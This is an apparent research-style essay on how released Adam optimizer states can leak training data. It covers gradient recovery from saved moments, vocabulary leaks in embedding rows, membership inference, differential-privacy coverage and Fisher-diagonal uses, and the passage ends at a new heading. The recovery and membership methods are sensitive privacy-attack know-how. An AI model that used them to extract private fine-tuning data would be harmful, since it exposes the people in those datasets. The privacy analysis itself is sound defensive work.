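$$m_1 = (1-\beta_1)\,g_1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad g_1 = \frac{m_1}{1-\beta_1}$$

In the worked example from the first section, $m$ was 0.04 after one step, and dividing it by 0.1 recovers the gradient, 0.4. Comparing the weights before and after that step shows only the gradient's signs, as Shi and colleagues note, because Adam's first step moves almost every weight by the full learning rate. Anyone who fine-tunes from a weights-only release starts with the moments at zero, so an optimizer state saved after the first step would expose the first batch's gradient.

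An attacker with the optimizer states from two consecutive steps can do the same at any later point in training by subtracting $\beta_1$ times the earlier $m$ from the later $m$ and dividing by $1-\beta_1$, as in the first section.

Gradient inversion also needs the weights at which the gradient arose, which are the weights before the update. The earlier of two consecutive states contains them. With a single state, the attacker can undo the last update, because the state holds almost everything that went into it:

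$$\theta_{t-1} = \theta_t + \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ comes from the schedule. AdamW also shrinks the weights by a known factor, which can be divided out. In the worked example, 0.497826 + 0.000242 gives 0.498068, the weight before the third step. This requires the 32-bit master weights, because both weights round to the same 16-bit value.

Precision also limits the subtraction, because dividing by $1-\beta_1 = 0.1$ magnifies any rounding error tenfold. This hardly matters for moments stored in a 32-bit format, but some newer training recipes keep $m$ in bf16, where rounding can shift a number by up to 0.4%. The recovered gradient could then be off by about 4% of $m$'s size. The version of the span test by Kalikman and colleagues might work on such a gradient even if the original test fails.

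States further apart leave a mixture. If $k$ steps separate them, the subtraction gives

$$m_t - \beta_1^{k}\, m_{t-k} = (1-\beta_1)\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\beta_1^{j}\, g_{t-j}$$

The right-hand side contains $k$ unknown gradients. A training state supplies three numbers for each parameter (the weight and the two moments), so when the states are more than three steps apart, there are more unknown gradients than equations. For states 1,000 steps apart, like those that EleutherAI saved for GPT-NeoX-20B, the earlier state does not help, because the factor $0.9^{1000}$ is about $10^{-46}$, too small for a 32-bit number to represent.

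### A pretraining run and a small fine-tune

In a pretraining run with 4 million tokens per step and $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the ten-step window of $m$ covers about 40 million tokens. The span test would need fewer tokens than the hidden width, which is 4,096 in a model like LLaMA-2 7B. A single batch has almost a thousand times that many, so the gradient's columns span the whole space and every token in the vocabulary passes the test. Two consecutive states would not help, because even the exact gradient of one batch covers 4 million tokens.

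Recovery could be possible in principle, because the gradient of a model with billions of parameters contains many more numbers than the batch has tokens. But the largest batches in the successful attacks on text held 128 sequences, most of them short, while BLOOM's held 2,048 passages of 2,048 tokens each. Recovering ordinary pretraining text from $m$ would take a much better method than any now published.

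Anything an attacker did extract would come from the end of the run, because the contribution of text from earlier months to $m$ has decayed away. This could still matter if a developer finished training on a small licensed or confidential dataset, because the moments would mostly reflect that dataset.

A small fine-tune is much more exposed. Suppose someone trains all the weights of a width-4,096 model on private messages, with 200 tokens in each step. A single batch is well within the limit for the span test, and so is the ten-step window of 2,000 tokens. However, $m$ also contains gradients from older batches. By the twenty-first step the run has processed 4,200 tokens, which is over the limit, and in a longer run the gradients from more than 20 steps back still make up 12% of $m$. An attacker would have to discard the weakest directions in $m$ as leftovers from older batches. *DAGER*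 already uses such a cutoff, but here it would also remove faint traces of the recent text.

The attacker does not face this problem if the fine-tune stops within 20 steps, or if it repeatedly trains on the same set of fewer than 4,096 tokens, since repeated sentences add almost no new directions. Petrov and colleagues tested a similar case, with 16 sentences over ten passes, but used plain gradient descent.

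Li and Li's method might suit $m$ even better. Its last stage estimates how strongly each candidate sentence contributes to the observed gradient. If it worked on $m$, a sentence from ten steps back would show up with about a third of the strength it would have had in the newest batch, so the attacker might also learn roughly when the model trained on it.

Many people instead fine-tune with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze the original weight matrix and train two thin matrices beside it. These share an inner dimension, the rank $r$, that is often far below the model's width $d$. The optimizer then keeps moments only for the thin matrices. The span test still works, but the number of tokens must be below $r$ instead of $d$. *DAGER* reached about 95% with a rank of 256 and batches of four short reviews.

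| Setting | Limit for the span test | One batch | Ten-step window of $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, width 4,096 | 4,096 tokens | 4,000,000: fails | 40,000,000: fails |
| Fine-tuning all weights, width 4,096 | 4,096 tokens | 200: passes | 2,000: passes, apart from older traces |
| Adapters of rank 256 | 256 tokens | 200: passes | 2,000: fails |
| Adapters of rank 16 | 16 tokens | 200: fails | 2,000: fails |

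Adapters therefore offer considerable protection against someone who only downloads the files, but much less if the attacker supplied the model. *MineGrad* (2026) describes an attacker who plants random token vectors in the model before the victim fine-tunes it, which makes it easier to tell from the adapters' gradients which words a batch contained. Shi and colleagues plant an adapter in which each neuron responds to at most one training example, so later examples don't overwrite that example's trace. They recovered between 59% and 79% of the fine-tuning examples from four language models.

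Shi and colleagues' attack uses the weights, but the same attacker could also use a published $m$. All the entries in $m$ for a neuron that fired only once decay at the same rate, so dividing the weight entries by the bias entry would still return the input, as in the example with 2 and 5.

### What the embedding rows show

A model looks up each token's vector in its embedding table. If a token doesn't occur in a batch, the gradient for its row is zero. The row's moments then only decay:

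$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1}$$

With a $\beta_2$ of 0.95, the $v$ entries in a token's embedding row decay to 36% of their earlier values after 20 steps without the token. Someone with two optimizer states saved 20 steps apart could conclude that the token hadn't appeared in between if every entry in its row had shrunk by exactly this factor.

One state can be enough for a rare token. Suppose that a token occurred in a single step, $k$ steps ago, and that its gradient was $g$. Each entry in its row then has $m = (1-\beta_1)\beta_1^k g$ and $v = (1-\beta_2)\beta_2^k g^2$. Dividing $m^2$ by $v$ removes the unknown gradient:

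$$\frac{m^2}{v} = \frac{(1-\beta_1)^2}{1-\beta_2}\left(\frac{\beta_1^2}{\beta_2}\right)^{k}$$

If a token occurred in only one recent step, its row of the embedding matrix reveals how long ago that was through the ratio of the squared first moment to the second moment. With Adam's decay rates set to β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95, this ratio is 0.2 if the token was in the latest batch and about 0.041 if it was last there ten steps ago. Equal ratios across the row also confirm that the token occurred in only one recent step, because the entries would differ if it had occurred in several. The calculation follows from Adam's update rule alone, but nobody seems to have published a test of it on a real training state.

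In pretraining, a batch of 4 million tokens contains most of the vocabulary, so the method could date only the rarest tokens. In a small fine-tune that starts with its moments set to zero, a row whose $v$ is still exactly zero belongs to a token that never appeared, unless the row's values were too small to store. The remaining rows reveal the private dataset's vocabulary. In a medical dataset, that could include drug names and fragments of surnames.

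Someone with the original model can recover much of this list without the optimizer state, by comparing the original and fine-tuned embedding tables to see which rows changed. The moments also give information about when those rows changed, and they reveal changes that are lost to rounding in 16-bit weights.

The method fails if the input embedding table also serves as the output layer, an arrangement called tied embeddings. The output layer assigns a probability to every token at every position, so every row gets a gradient at every step. The method also fails if the embedding table was frozen, as it often is with adapters.

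### The claim that Adam hides the data

Hu, Ren and colleagues (2024) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Gradients Stand-in for Defending Deep Leakage in Federated Learning*. They propose that clients run their gradients through Adam's formula and send the server the result, $\hat m/(\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon)$, instead of the gradient. They claim that no one could infer details of the private data from this stand-in.

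In their proof, Hu and colleagues differentiate the stand-in with respect to the gradient and find that the derivative depends on the previous $m$, which the client keeps secret. This doesn't establish their claim, because a formula can contain a secret and still reveal a great deal about its other inputs. At the first step, the previous $m$ is known to be zero, and the stand-in is the sign of every entry in the gradient. They also describe an attack called GLAUS that reconstructs images from an approximate gradient built partly from leaked signs.

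The experiments do show that existing attacks do badly against the stand-in. They used image classifiers and a batch size of one, which is the easiest case for an attacker. One measure was structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. For handwritten digits and a small network, the strongest attack's score fell from 1.000 to about zero. In the worst case for the defence, on a larger network, it fell only from 0.917 to 0.434. All the attacks were designed for other kinds of update, and none accounted for Adam's formula.

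The defence works only while $m$ and $v$ stay with the client, because anyone who has $m$ doesn't need to reverse the stand-in. It therefore doesn't protect a developer who publishes optimizer states.

### Reconstruction from the final weights

The choice of optimizer also affects what the finished weights reveal. *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum, 2026) studied this with small image classifiers. If training continues long after a classifier has learned all its examples, the weights drift towards a particular solution. With plain gradient descent (SGD), that solution is a weighted sum of gradients from the training examples closest to the boundary between classes. The attacker searches for images whose gradients, weighted and summed, match the finished weights.

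Muon and Adam lead to different solutions, so Habani and colleagues derived a version of the attack for each. Adam's version is the weakest because its equation depends only on which weights are largest and on their signs. The researchers trained each classifier on 500 images, either handwritten digits (MNIST) or small photographs (CIFAR-10), and averaged the structural similarity of the 30 best reconstructions. They regard reconstructions that score above 0.4 as recognisable.

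| Task | Muon | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even digits | 0.431 | 0.346 | 0.249 |
| CIFAR-10, vehicles or animals | 0.551 | 0.229 | 0.138 |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 0.534 | 0.383 | 0.207 |

Muon's lead over SGD came partly from differences in training time. With 100 photographs and SGD trained to the same low loss, the gap narrowed, with Muon scoring 0.698 and SGD 0.623. Adam scored lowest for every dataset size and network tested. The attack depends on the classifier fitting its examples almost perfectly, which is very different from pretraining a language model on hundreds of billions of tokens.

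Adam's resistance may be specific to this attack. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) considers an attacker who has every training example except one and tries to reconstruct the missing image from the weights. That attacker did about as well against models trained with Adam as against models trained by gradient descent with momentum, and sometimes much better. With 5,000 known images and 500 passes over the data, the average squared error was 0.014 for Adam and 0.076 for momentum.

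In Habani and colleagues' study, the attacker knows the final weights, the architecture and the optimizer, but not the moments or any intermediate weights. The study's ranking of optimizers therefore does not show which one's saved state would leak most. A developer who chose Adam because its final weights resisted this attack, and then published the full training state, would also release a weighted average of recent gradients, which the study did not test.

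## Membership inference and differential privacy when more than the weights is released

Someone who can't reconstruct a passage from the released files may still be able to check whether a passage they already have was in the training data. This is called membership inference, and it is easier than reconstruction because the answer is only yes or no. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tested it in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* on models trained with commercial services from Google and Amazon. One dataset held hospital discharge records, where membership alone shows that a person was a patient. In most settings, revealing membership does little harm by itself. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) explain in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* that researchers mainly use membership inference to gauge leaks that could do more harm.

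### Scoring an attack

A membership attack gives each candidate a score, and the attacker treats every candidate that scores above a threshold as a member. The true-positive rate is the share of real members above the threshold, the false-positive rate is the share of non-members above it, and lowering the threshold raises both.

The area under the curve (AUC) combines all possible thresholds into one number. It is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. An attack that identifies a few members with near certainty can still have a poor AUC, so researchers also report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, often 0.1%. Suppose an attack has a true-positive rate of 7.5% at that false-positive rate. Tested on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, it flags 750 members and 10 non-members.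 It misses most members, but almost 99% of the examples it flags are members.

### What language models already reveal

The simplest attack uses the model's loss on the candidate, since models tend to predict their training text better than new text. But some passages are easy to predict even if the model never trained on them. In the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), the attacker accounts for this by training reference models on similar data, some with the candidate and some without, then checking which group's losses on the candidate are more like the target model's.

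In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran LiRA on a much larger scale than earlier work. They trained over 4,000 language models on web text and used 128 reference models in each attack. For the main comparison, they trained each model for one pass over its data, with about 20 tokens per parameter.

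| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

When models went through their training data only once, the attack beat guessing for every model, but its AUC never reached 0.7. Repeated passes made models more vulnerable: over ten passes, the AUC for the 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 to 0.797. Some earlier studies had reported AUCs of about 0.8 for ordinary language models, but they used newer text as the non-members, so the attacks may have detected the text's age rather than whether the model had trained on it.

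Hayes and colleagues also found that examples from late in training were easier to identify. The same examples dominate Adam's moments, so an attacker with the optimizer state would learn the most about text that is already the easiest to identify from the weights.

Identifying a training passage can be much easier than getting the model to reproduce it. Of the 1,000 candidates with the highest scores, 713 were members of the training set, but an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest of them.

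### The inverse-Hessian attack

LiRA needs only a model's outputs. A 2019 proof by Sablayrolles and colleagues seemed to show that an attacker would gain nothing from also having the weights, because the best possible attack depended only on the loss. Suri and colleagues argue that the proof doesn't apply to models trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), because it assumes that the probability of ending training at particular weights depends only on their training loss. In practice, SGD takes steps of a fixed, fairly large size, so the final weights scatter around a minimum of the loss in a pattern that depends on the loss's curvature.

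Adding one record to the dataset moves that minimum slightly. The attack estimates whether the final weights are closer to the minimum with the record or to the one without it. Gradients and curvature are enough to do this. If the loss for a single weight is $\tfrac12 h(w-w^*)^2$, its gradient is $h(w-w^*)$, and dividing by the curvature $h$ gives the distance to the minimum $w^*$. With many weights, the Hessian $H$, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, takes the place of $h$. Without the small terms for weight decay, a record $z$ has the score

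$$\frac{\ell(z)}{1+\mu} - \frac{1}{\alpha}\left[\frac{1}{n}\left\|H^{-1}\nabla \ell(z)\right\|^2 + 2\left(H^{-1}\nabla L_0\right)^{\top}\left(H^{-1}\nabla \ell(z)\right)\right]$$

Here $\ell(z)$ is the record's loss, $L_0$ is the loss on all the other training records, $n$ is the number of records, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\mu$ is the momentum constant. The bracket is proportional to the squared distance from the minimum with the record minus the squared distance from the minimum without it, so it tends to be lower for members, which raises their score.

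The formula requires the weights, learning rate and momentum. A weights-only release may omit the last two, but a full training state usually includes them in its configuration.

Suri and colleagues tested the attack on three small models. One sorted shoppers' purchase records into 100 categories, one classified handwritten digits as odd or even, and one recognised items of clothing.

| Attack | Purchases, AUC | Digits, AUC | Clothing, AUC | Purchases, true positives at 0.1% false positives |
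|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss only | 0.531 | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.00% |
| LiRA | 0.644 | 0.568 | 0.578 | 0.98% |
| Inverse-Hessian | 0.703 | 0.542 | 0.594 | 7.52% |

The inverse-Hessian attack did this without any reference models, but it assumes that the attacker knows every training record except the one in question. This knowledge doesn't fully explain the attack's advantage. On a smaller version of the purchase data, the attack had an AUC of 0.791, against 0.737 for an output-only attack with the same knowledge. But the attack depends heavily on knowing the other records. Its AUC fell to 0.733 when the attacker knew only 90% of them, and to 0.577 at 20%. It also performed worse than LiRA on a deeper network. Suri and colleagues therefore present it as a tool for developers and auditors who have the training data.

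### Possible uses for the moments

Curvature takes a lot of computation. For a billion-parameter model, $H$ would have a billion rows and a billion columns. An approximation avoids storing the matrix, but it took 85 seconds per record on a network with only about 22,500 parameters.

Adam's second moment, $v$, might be a substitute for $H$ that takes little computation. It is a rough estimate of the Fisher diagonal, which often resembles the diagonal of $H$ near the end of training. Instead of inverting $H$, an attacker could divide each entry of a record's gradient by the matching entry of $v$, suitably rescaled. There appears to be no published test of this.

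There are good reasons to doubt it would work well. The theory covers SGD, not Adam, and $v$ ignores how weights interact. The attack is also sensitive to errors in the curvature. On the deeper network, Suri and colleagues raised the AUC from 0.691 to 0.768 just by changing the constant they added to stabilise $H$.

A second attack could use $v$ in a similar way. *LeakBoost* (Taub, Grabovski et al., 2026) uses the weights of an image classifier to build an artificial image that activates the network in much the same way as the candidate. It passes this image to an existing detector, which scales its gradient by the inverse covariance of gradients. This raised the AUC from 0.53–0.62 to 0.81–0.88. The diagonal of that covariance is another quantity that $v$ might approximate, but *LeakBoost* used only the trained model.

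The first moment, $m$, could help with the other obstacle, the attacker's need to know the rest of the dataset. Suri and colleagues' attacker uses those records to compute their average gradient, and $m$ is already an average of recent gradients. In pretraining, the recent batches are too small a sample of the data for $m$ to replace that average, but in a small fine-tune they may include most of the dataset.

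An attacker could also use $m$ more directly, by computing the candidate's gradient at the saved weights and taking its dot product with $m$. If the candidate was in a recent batch, its gradient is one of the terms in $m$, which tends to raise the dot product. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (Steinke, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar dot product to detect planted gradients in a model's final weights.

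A simplified calculation gives an idea of how well this could work. Suppose that a batch holds $B$ examples and that all gradients have the same length and point in independent, random directions in $d$ dimensions. A candidate from $k$ steps ago then scores above the average non-member by

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{B}}\;\beta_1^{\,k}\,\sqrt{1-\beta_1^2}$$

standard deviations. With BLOOM's batches of 2,048 passages and a $\beta_1$ of 0.9, a passage from the latest batch would stand out by 9.6 standard deviations if $d$ were a million, but by only about 1 if $d$ were 10,000. Real gradients have a lot in common, so the effective $d$ is much smaller than the number of parameters, and nobody seems to have measured it for this purpose. The calculation does show that membership inference doesn't face the hard limit on batch size that stops the span test.

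Such an attack would reach back only about 44 steps, less than 0.05% of BLOOM's training run. Even a perfect test for those steps would add less than 0.05 percentage points to the true-positive rate over the whole training set. In a fine-tune on 10,000 examples with batches of 32, the same 44 steps would cover 14% of the data.

### Gains from earlier checkpoints

A published series of checkpoints can also help an attacker, but the evidence for this comes from the weights. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) studies attackers without the resources to train reference models. The attacker runs the target model on a candidate image and on its "neighbours", which are similar images that were not in the training data. If the model is much more confident about the candidate than about its neighbours, the candidate was probably in the training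 data.

A model that has memorised the candidate may also be too confident about its close neighbours, which hides the difference between them. Rita and colleagues therefore scored the candidate with the final model and the neighbours with an early checkpoint, from before the model had memorised much. On the CIFAR-100 image dataset, this raised the true-positive rate from 74.9% to 99.0% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

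That result is less impressive than it looks, because an existing loss-based attack already reached 99.3% on CIFAR-100, where the models overfit heavily. The CIFAR-10 results are more informative. The strongest version of the new attack, which combined computer-generated neighbours with an early checkpoint, found 85.0% of members, compared with 23.4% for the loss-based attack and 97.0% for LiRA, which uses reference models.

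Rita and colleagues gave the candidate images wrong labels to make the models memorise them, then chose the checkpoint that leaked most. An outsider who didn't know the true members couldn't make that choice, and Rita and colleagues consider the method best suited to internal audits. The attack uses no optimizer state, so it would work equally well on a series of weights-only checkpoints. The result is a reason for caution about publishing intermediate weights, but it doesn't count towards the marginal risk of releasing the moments.

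### How differential privacy covers the moments

Experiments like these can't rule out a better attack. Habani and colleagues, for example, found Adam's final weights hard to attack but offer no formal guarantee. Differential privacy does provide one. A training procedure $\mathcal{M}$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one example and any set $O$ of possible outputs,

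$$P[\mathcal{M}(D)\in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[\mathcal{M}(D')\in O] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure, such as 0.00001. Under this guarantee, a membership inference attack's true-positive rate can't exceed $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its false-positive rate, plus $\delta$. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can find more than about 0.27% of members.

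The usual method is differentially private SGD (DP-SGD). At each step, the program computes a separate gradient for every example, shortens any that are longer than a limit $C$, adds them up and adds random noise:

$$\tilde g_t = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i}\mathrm{clip}(g_{t,i},\,C) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\right)$$

Clipping limits how much one example can contribute, and the noise hides a contribution of that size. BLOOM's training clipped the gradient of the whole batch and added no noise, so its clipping gives no such protection.

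Two properties, composition and post-processing, extend the guarantee to the optimizer state. Composition lets an analyst add up the privacy losses of all the steps. Post-processing means that no later calculation can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private data again. *Recycling Scraps* (Shejwalkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) explains that the standard analysis of DP-SGD therefore covers every intermediate version of the weights as well as the last. The paper uses this result to average checkpoints for better accuracy without additional privacy loss.

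The same reasoning applies to the moments $m$ and $v$, although Shejwalkar and colleagues discuss only weights. In DP-SGD, the difference between two consecutive sets of weights is the noised gradient times the learning rate, so someone who sees every version of the weights can recover every noised gradient. If the program computes $m$ and $v$ from noised gradients alone, publishing them can't raise the privacy loss above the standard DP-SGD bound.

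This holds for the private versions of AdamW studied in *DP-AdamW* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2025), provided that their moments use only noised gradients. Squaring a noised gradient makes $v$ too large, on average by the variance of the noise, which is $\sigma^2C^2/B^2$ for each entry. One version, DP-AdamW-BC, corrects this bias. The correction depends only on training settings, so it shouldn't need any stored array beyond AdamW's $m$ and $v$. Privacy is the same whether the program subtracts the bias before saving $v$ or only when it updates the weights, since anyone who knows the settings could do the subtraction. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the correction consistently lowered accuracy, so developers may prefer the uncorrected version.

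The differential privacy guarantee could fail if a program updated the optimizer's moments before adding the noise, or saved raw gradients for debugging. A saved random-number generator seed could also let someone regenerate the noise and subtract it. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, 2024) points out that standard analyses often rely on the attacker not knowing which examples went into which batch. The data loader's state could reveal this to someone who has all of the dataset except the example in question. A developer who publishes moments from differentially private training should therefore leave out the random-number and data-loader files.

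### Analyses that assume only the final weights

The standard differential privacy analysis is pessimistic about a weights-only release because it assumes the attacker has seen every training step. Some researchers have tried to show that the privacy loss is smaller when the intermediate steps stay hidden, since noise from later steps should mask the influence of examples used earlier. They have proved this for convex training losses, but neural networks have non-convex losses, so those proofs don't apply to them.

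Cebere and colleagues tested how much privacy is gained by hiding a neural network's intermediate weights. They inserted an artificial gradient during training and tried to detect it from the final weights. When they inserted it at every step, they detected it as well as the standard analysis allows, so hiding the intermediate weights gave no added protection. When they inserted it every fifth or twenty-fifth step, they fell short of that limit. They reached the limit with a gradient inserted only once, but only by designing an artificial loss and using batches that were large relative to the noise. With small batches, hiding the intermediate weights seemed to give some protection.

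Steinke and colleagues offer a way to estimate this protection before training. They treat the loss as if it were linear, so that gradients don't depend on the weights. The final weights are then the starting weights minus a multiple of the sum of all the clipped gradients and all the noise. Over $T$ steps, with a probability $q$ that an example enters any given batch, the attacker has to tell these two distributions apart:

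$$\mathrm{Binomial}(T,q)+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2T) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2T)$$

The first applies if the example was in the dataset and the second if it wasn't. The noise from all $T$ steps protects the example, even if it entered only one batch.

Publishing $m$ violates this assumption because $m$ contains little of the noise from earlier steps. Under the same linear model, an example that appeared once, in the last batch, has a signal-to-noise ratio of $1/(\sigma\sqrt{T})$ in the final weights and $\sqrt{1-\beta_1^2}/\sigma$ in $m$. After 1,000 steps with a $\beta_1$ of 0.9, the ratio is about 14 times as high in $m$. The estimate for the final weights then no longer covers everything the attacker can see, so the developer has to return to the standard analysis.

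### The difference for a fine-tuned Gemma 2

Steinke and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 language model on PersonaChat, a dataset of conversations, with three batch sizes. In the table, the measured $\varepsilon$ is the leakage their attack on the final weights could demonstrate. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Batch size | Standard ε, every step visible | Estimated ε, final weights only | Measured ε | Perplexity |
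|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 | 24.3 |
| 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 | 24.2 |
| 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 24.8 |

If a developer trained with batches of 512 and publishes only the weights, the estimate of 6.0 would limit an attacker with a false-positive rate of 0.1% to finding about 40% of members. This isn't a proven limit even for the weights, since Steinke and colleagues constructed artificial cases in which the final weights recorded the whole training history. If the developer also publishes $m$, only the standard figure of 26 still applies. Since $e^{26}$ is about 200 billion, it sets no useful limit on any practical attack.

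The actual leakage to an attacker with the final weights and one $m$ is probably well below 26, because the standard analysis assumes that the attacker sees every step, while a single $m$ mostly reflects a few of them. Nobody appears to have published an analysis of this case. A dense series of optimizer states would come much closer to what the standard analysis assumes.

A developer who plans to publish the optimizer state could instead train with batches of 2,048. The standard $\varepsilon$ would then be 8, and the model would predict text slightly better than with batches of 512. This guarantee is proven and covers the moments, but it is weak. It sets no useful limit at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, though at 0.01% it would limit any attacker to finding about 30% of members.

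## What second moments and schedules reveal about the model and its training run

An optimizer state also contains information about the model and how the developer trained it. Adam's second moment, $v$, indicates which weights the model's predictions depend on most. The step counter and learning-rate schedule show how long the run lasted and, if it was unfinished, how long the developer planned to train. A recipient can learn much of this from the weights or the developer's publications, which limits how much more the optimizer state discloses.

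### The Fisher diagonal

Changing some weights slightly makes a large difference to a model's predictions, while changing others makes almost none. The Fisher diagonal measures this sensitivity with one number per weight. To compute it, a researcher gives the model an input $x$, draws an output $\hat y$ from the probabilities the model assigns, and calculates how fast the logarithm of that output's probability changes with each weight. Squaring this rate and averaging over many inputs and outputs gives

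$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim p(y|x,\theta)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y\mid x,\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

Near the end of training, $F_i$ also approximates the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss rises as weight $i$ moves away from its current value. Researchers often replace the random draw with the correct label or next token from the data, which gives the "empirical" Fisher. Li and colleagues used this version for their comparisons when they studied whether $v$ can replace the Fisher diagonal.

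### How v differs

Adam squares the average gradient of a batch, whereas the empirical Fisher squares each example's gradient before averaging. If each example's gradient for some weight is +3 or −3 with equal probability, the Fisher value is 9. In a batch of two, the average gradient is +3 or −3 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its square averages 4.5, half the Fisher value. *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (Mahdavinia, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) derives the general rule that Adam's second moment $v$ is roughly the Fisher diagonal divided by the batch size. The derivation assumes that training has nearly converged and that the model's probabilities match the data. The difference in scale often doesn't matter, because many applications only compare one weight with another.

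The second moment also includes gradients from earlier steps, when the weights were slightly different. A lower $\beta_2$ shortens this history but leaves fewer batches in the average, which makes $v$ noisier. If a weight's batch gradients follow a normal distribution around zero, the typical random error in its entry of $v$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\beta_2)}{1+\beta_2}}$$

as a fraction of the true value. This comes to 3% for a $\beta_2$ of 0.999 and 23% for 0.95, however many tokens each batch contains. GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM both used 0.95, so their published states give a rougher picture of each weight than a state trained with Adam's default.

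### Tests of v as a substitute

Kingma and Ba asserted in 2014 that $v$ approximates the Fisher diagonal, but they didn't test it. Li and colleagues tested the claim in six settings covering five applications. Each setting included a baseline that used no Fisher information.

| Setting | Fisher | v | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging eight T5 language models, accuracy | 53.6% | 58.0% | 48.5% |
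| Merging RoBERTa text classifiers, accuracy | 94.0% | 94.0% | 93.9% |
| Pruning 75% of an image classifier, accuracy | 64.8% | 63.9% | 58.8% |
| Choosing which fine-tuned BERT weights to keep, average score | 82.4 | 82.3 | 73.2 |
| Task similarity within the classification and regression group, reciprocal rank | 0.421 | 0.468 | 0.136 |
| Learning image classes in stages, accuracy | 76.0% | 75.3% | 61.8% |

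Merging combines several fine-tuned models into one by averaging their weights, giving more influence to the model that is more sensitive to each weight. If a weight is 0.2 in one model, with a sensitivity of 9, and 0.8 in another, with a sensitivity of 1, the merged weight is (9 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8) / 10 = 0.26. Pruning sets weights to zero, starting with those that have the smallest product of sensitivity and squared value.

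The T5 result makes $v$ look better than it is. It came from merging each model's last checkpoint. When Li and colleagues merged the most accurate checkpoints instead, the Fisher reached 59.0% and $v$ only 55.1%. They suspect that $v$ hadn't accumulated over enough steps in the earlier checkpoints.

The task-similarity test is the most relevant to disclosure. Li and colleagues fine-tuned BERT separately on 22 datasets and used the resulting $v$ arrays to predict which dataset would best prepare the model for another. They scored the predictions by reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the method ranks the best dataset first, 1/2 if second, and so on. For both groups of datasets, $v$ beat the Fisher when the candidates came from the same group. When the candidates came from all the datasets, $v$ did worse, scoring 0.261 against the Fisher's 0.312 for classification and regression tasks and 0.301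 against 0.350 for question answering. It still did far better than ranking the datasets by size, so a $v$ array contains some information about the kind of data used in training.

Li and colleagues also tried a $\beta_2$ of 0.95 for learning in stages. Accuracy on the image task fell from 75.3% to 72.8%, still well above the baseline. The $v$ array from a typical pretraining run may therefore still be useful despite its noise.

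In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on OPT-125M, a small language model. They pruned it gradually while continuing to train it, and chose which weights to remove using either Adam's $v$ or an empirical Fisher recomputed from 128, 512 or 2,048 text samples. The table shows perplexity on two text collections, WikiText-2 and C4, where lower is better.

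| Source of sensitivity | 70% removed, WikiText-2 | 70% removed, C4 | 90% removed, WikiText-2 | 90% removed, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam's v | 30.77 | 29.16 | 43.84 | 39.15 |
| Fisher, 128 samples | 31.32 | 29.61 | 44.51 | 39.76 |
| Fisher, 512 samples | 30.96 | 29.54 | 43.79 | 39.39 |
| Fisher, 2,048 samples | 31.17 | 29.62 | 43.96 | 39.24 |

The differences are small, and using sixteen times as many samples hardly improved the Fisher's results. Jang and colleagues produced the $v$ in this test by training OPT's published weights on public text, which anyone with those weights could do, rather than getting it from OPT's developer.

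### A 12.6 MB version of v

Mahdavinia and colleagues used $v$ on a larger scale. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B into five specialist models, for mathematics, code, knowledge recall and two kinds of instruction-following. Before merging the models, they scored each weight's change in each model by multiplying the square of the change by the weight's $v$, then kept the highest-scoring changes and undid the rest. The merged model's average score was 0.582, compared with 0.551 for plain averaging. Most of the benefit came from selecting the changes. When they kept all the changes and used $v$ only to weight the average, the score was 0.536.

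They also compressed the second moments by storing only the row and column sums of $v$ and estimating the individual entries from them. This shrank the array from 29.9 GB to 12.6 MB, and the merged model's score fell only to 0.571. The useful content of $v$ is therefore small enough to email, so a limit on large file transfers wouldn't keep it inside a laboratory.

Compressing $v$ doesn't make it safe to publish either. An embedding row that received no gradient still has a sum of zero, so the compressed file would leak a fine-tuning dataset's vocabulary just as the full one would.

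### What Shampoo's matrices add

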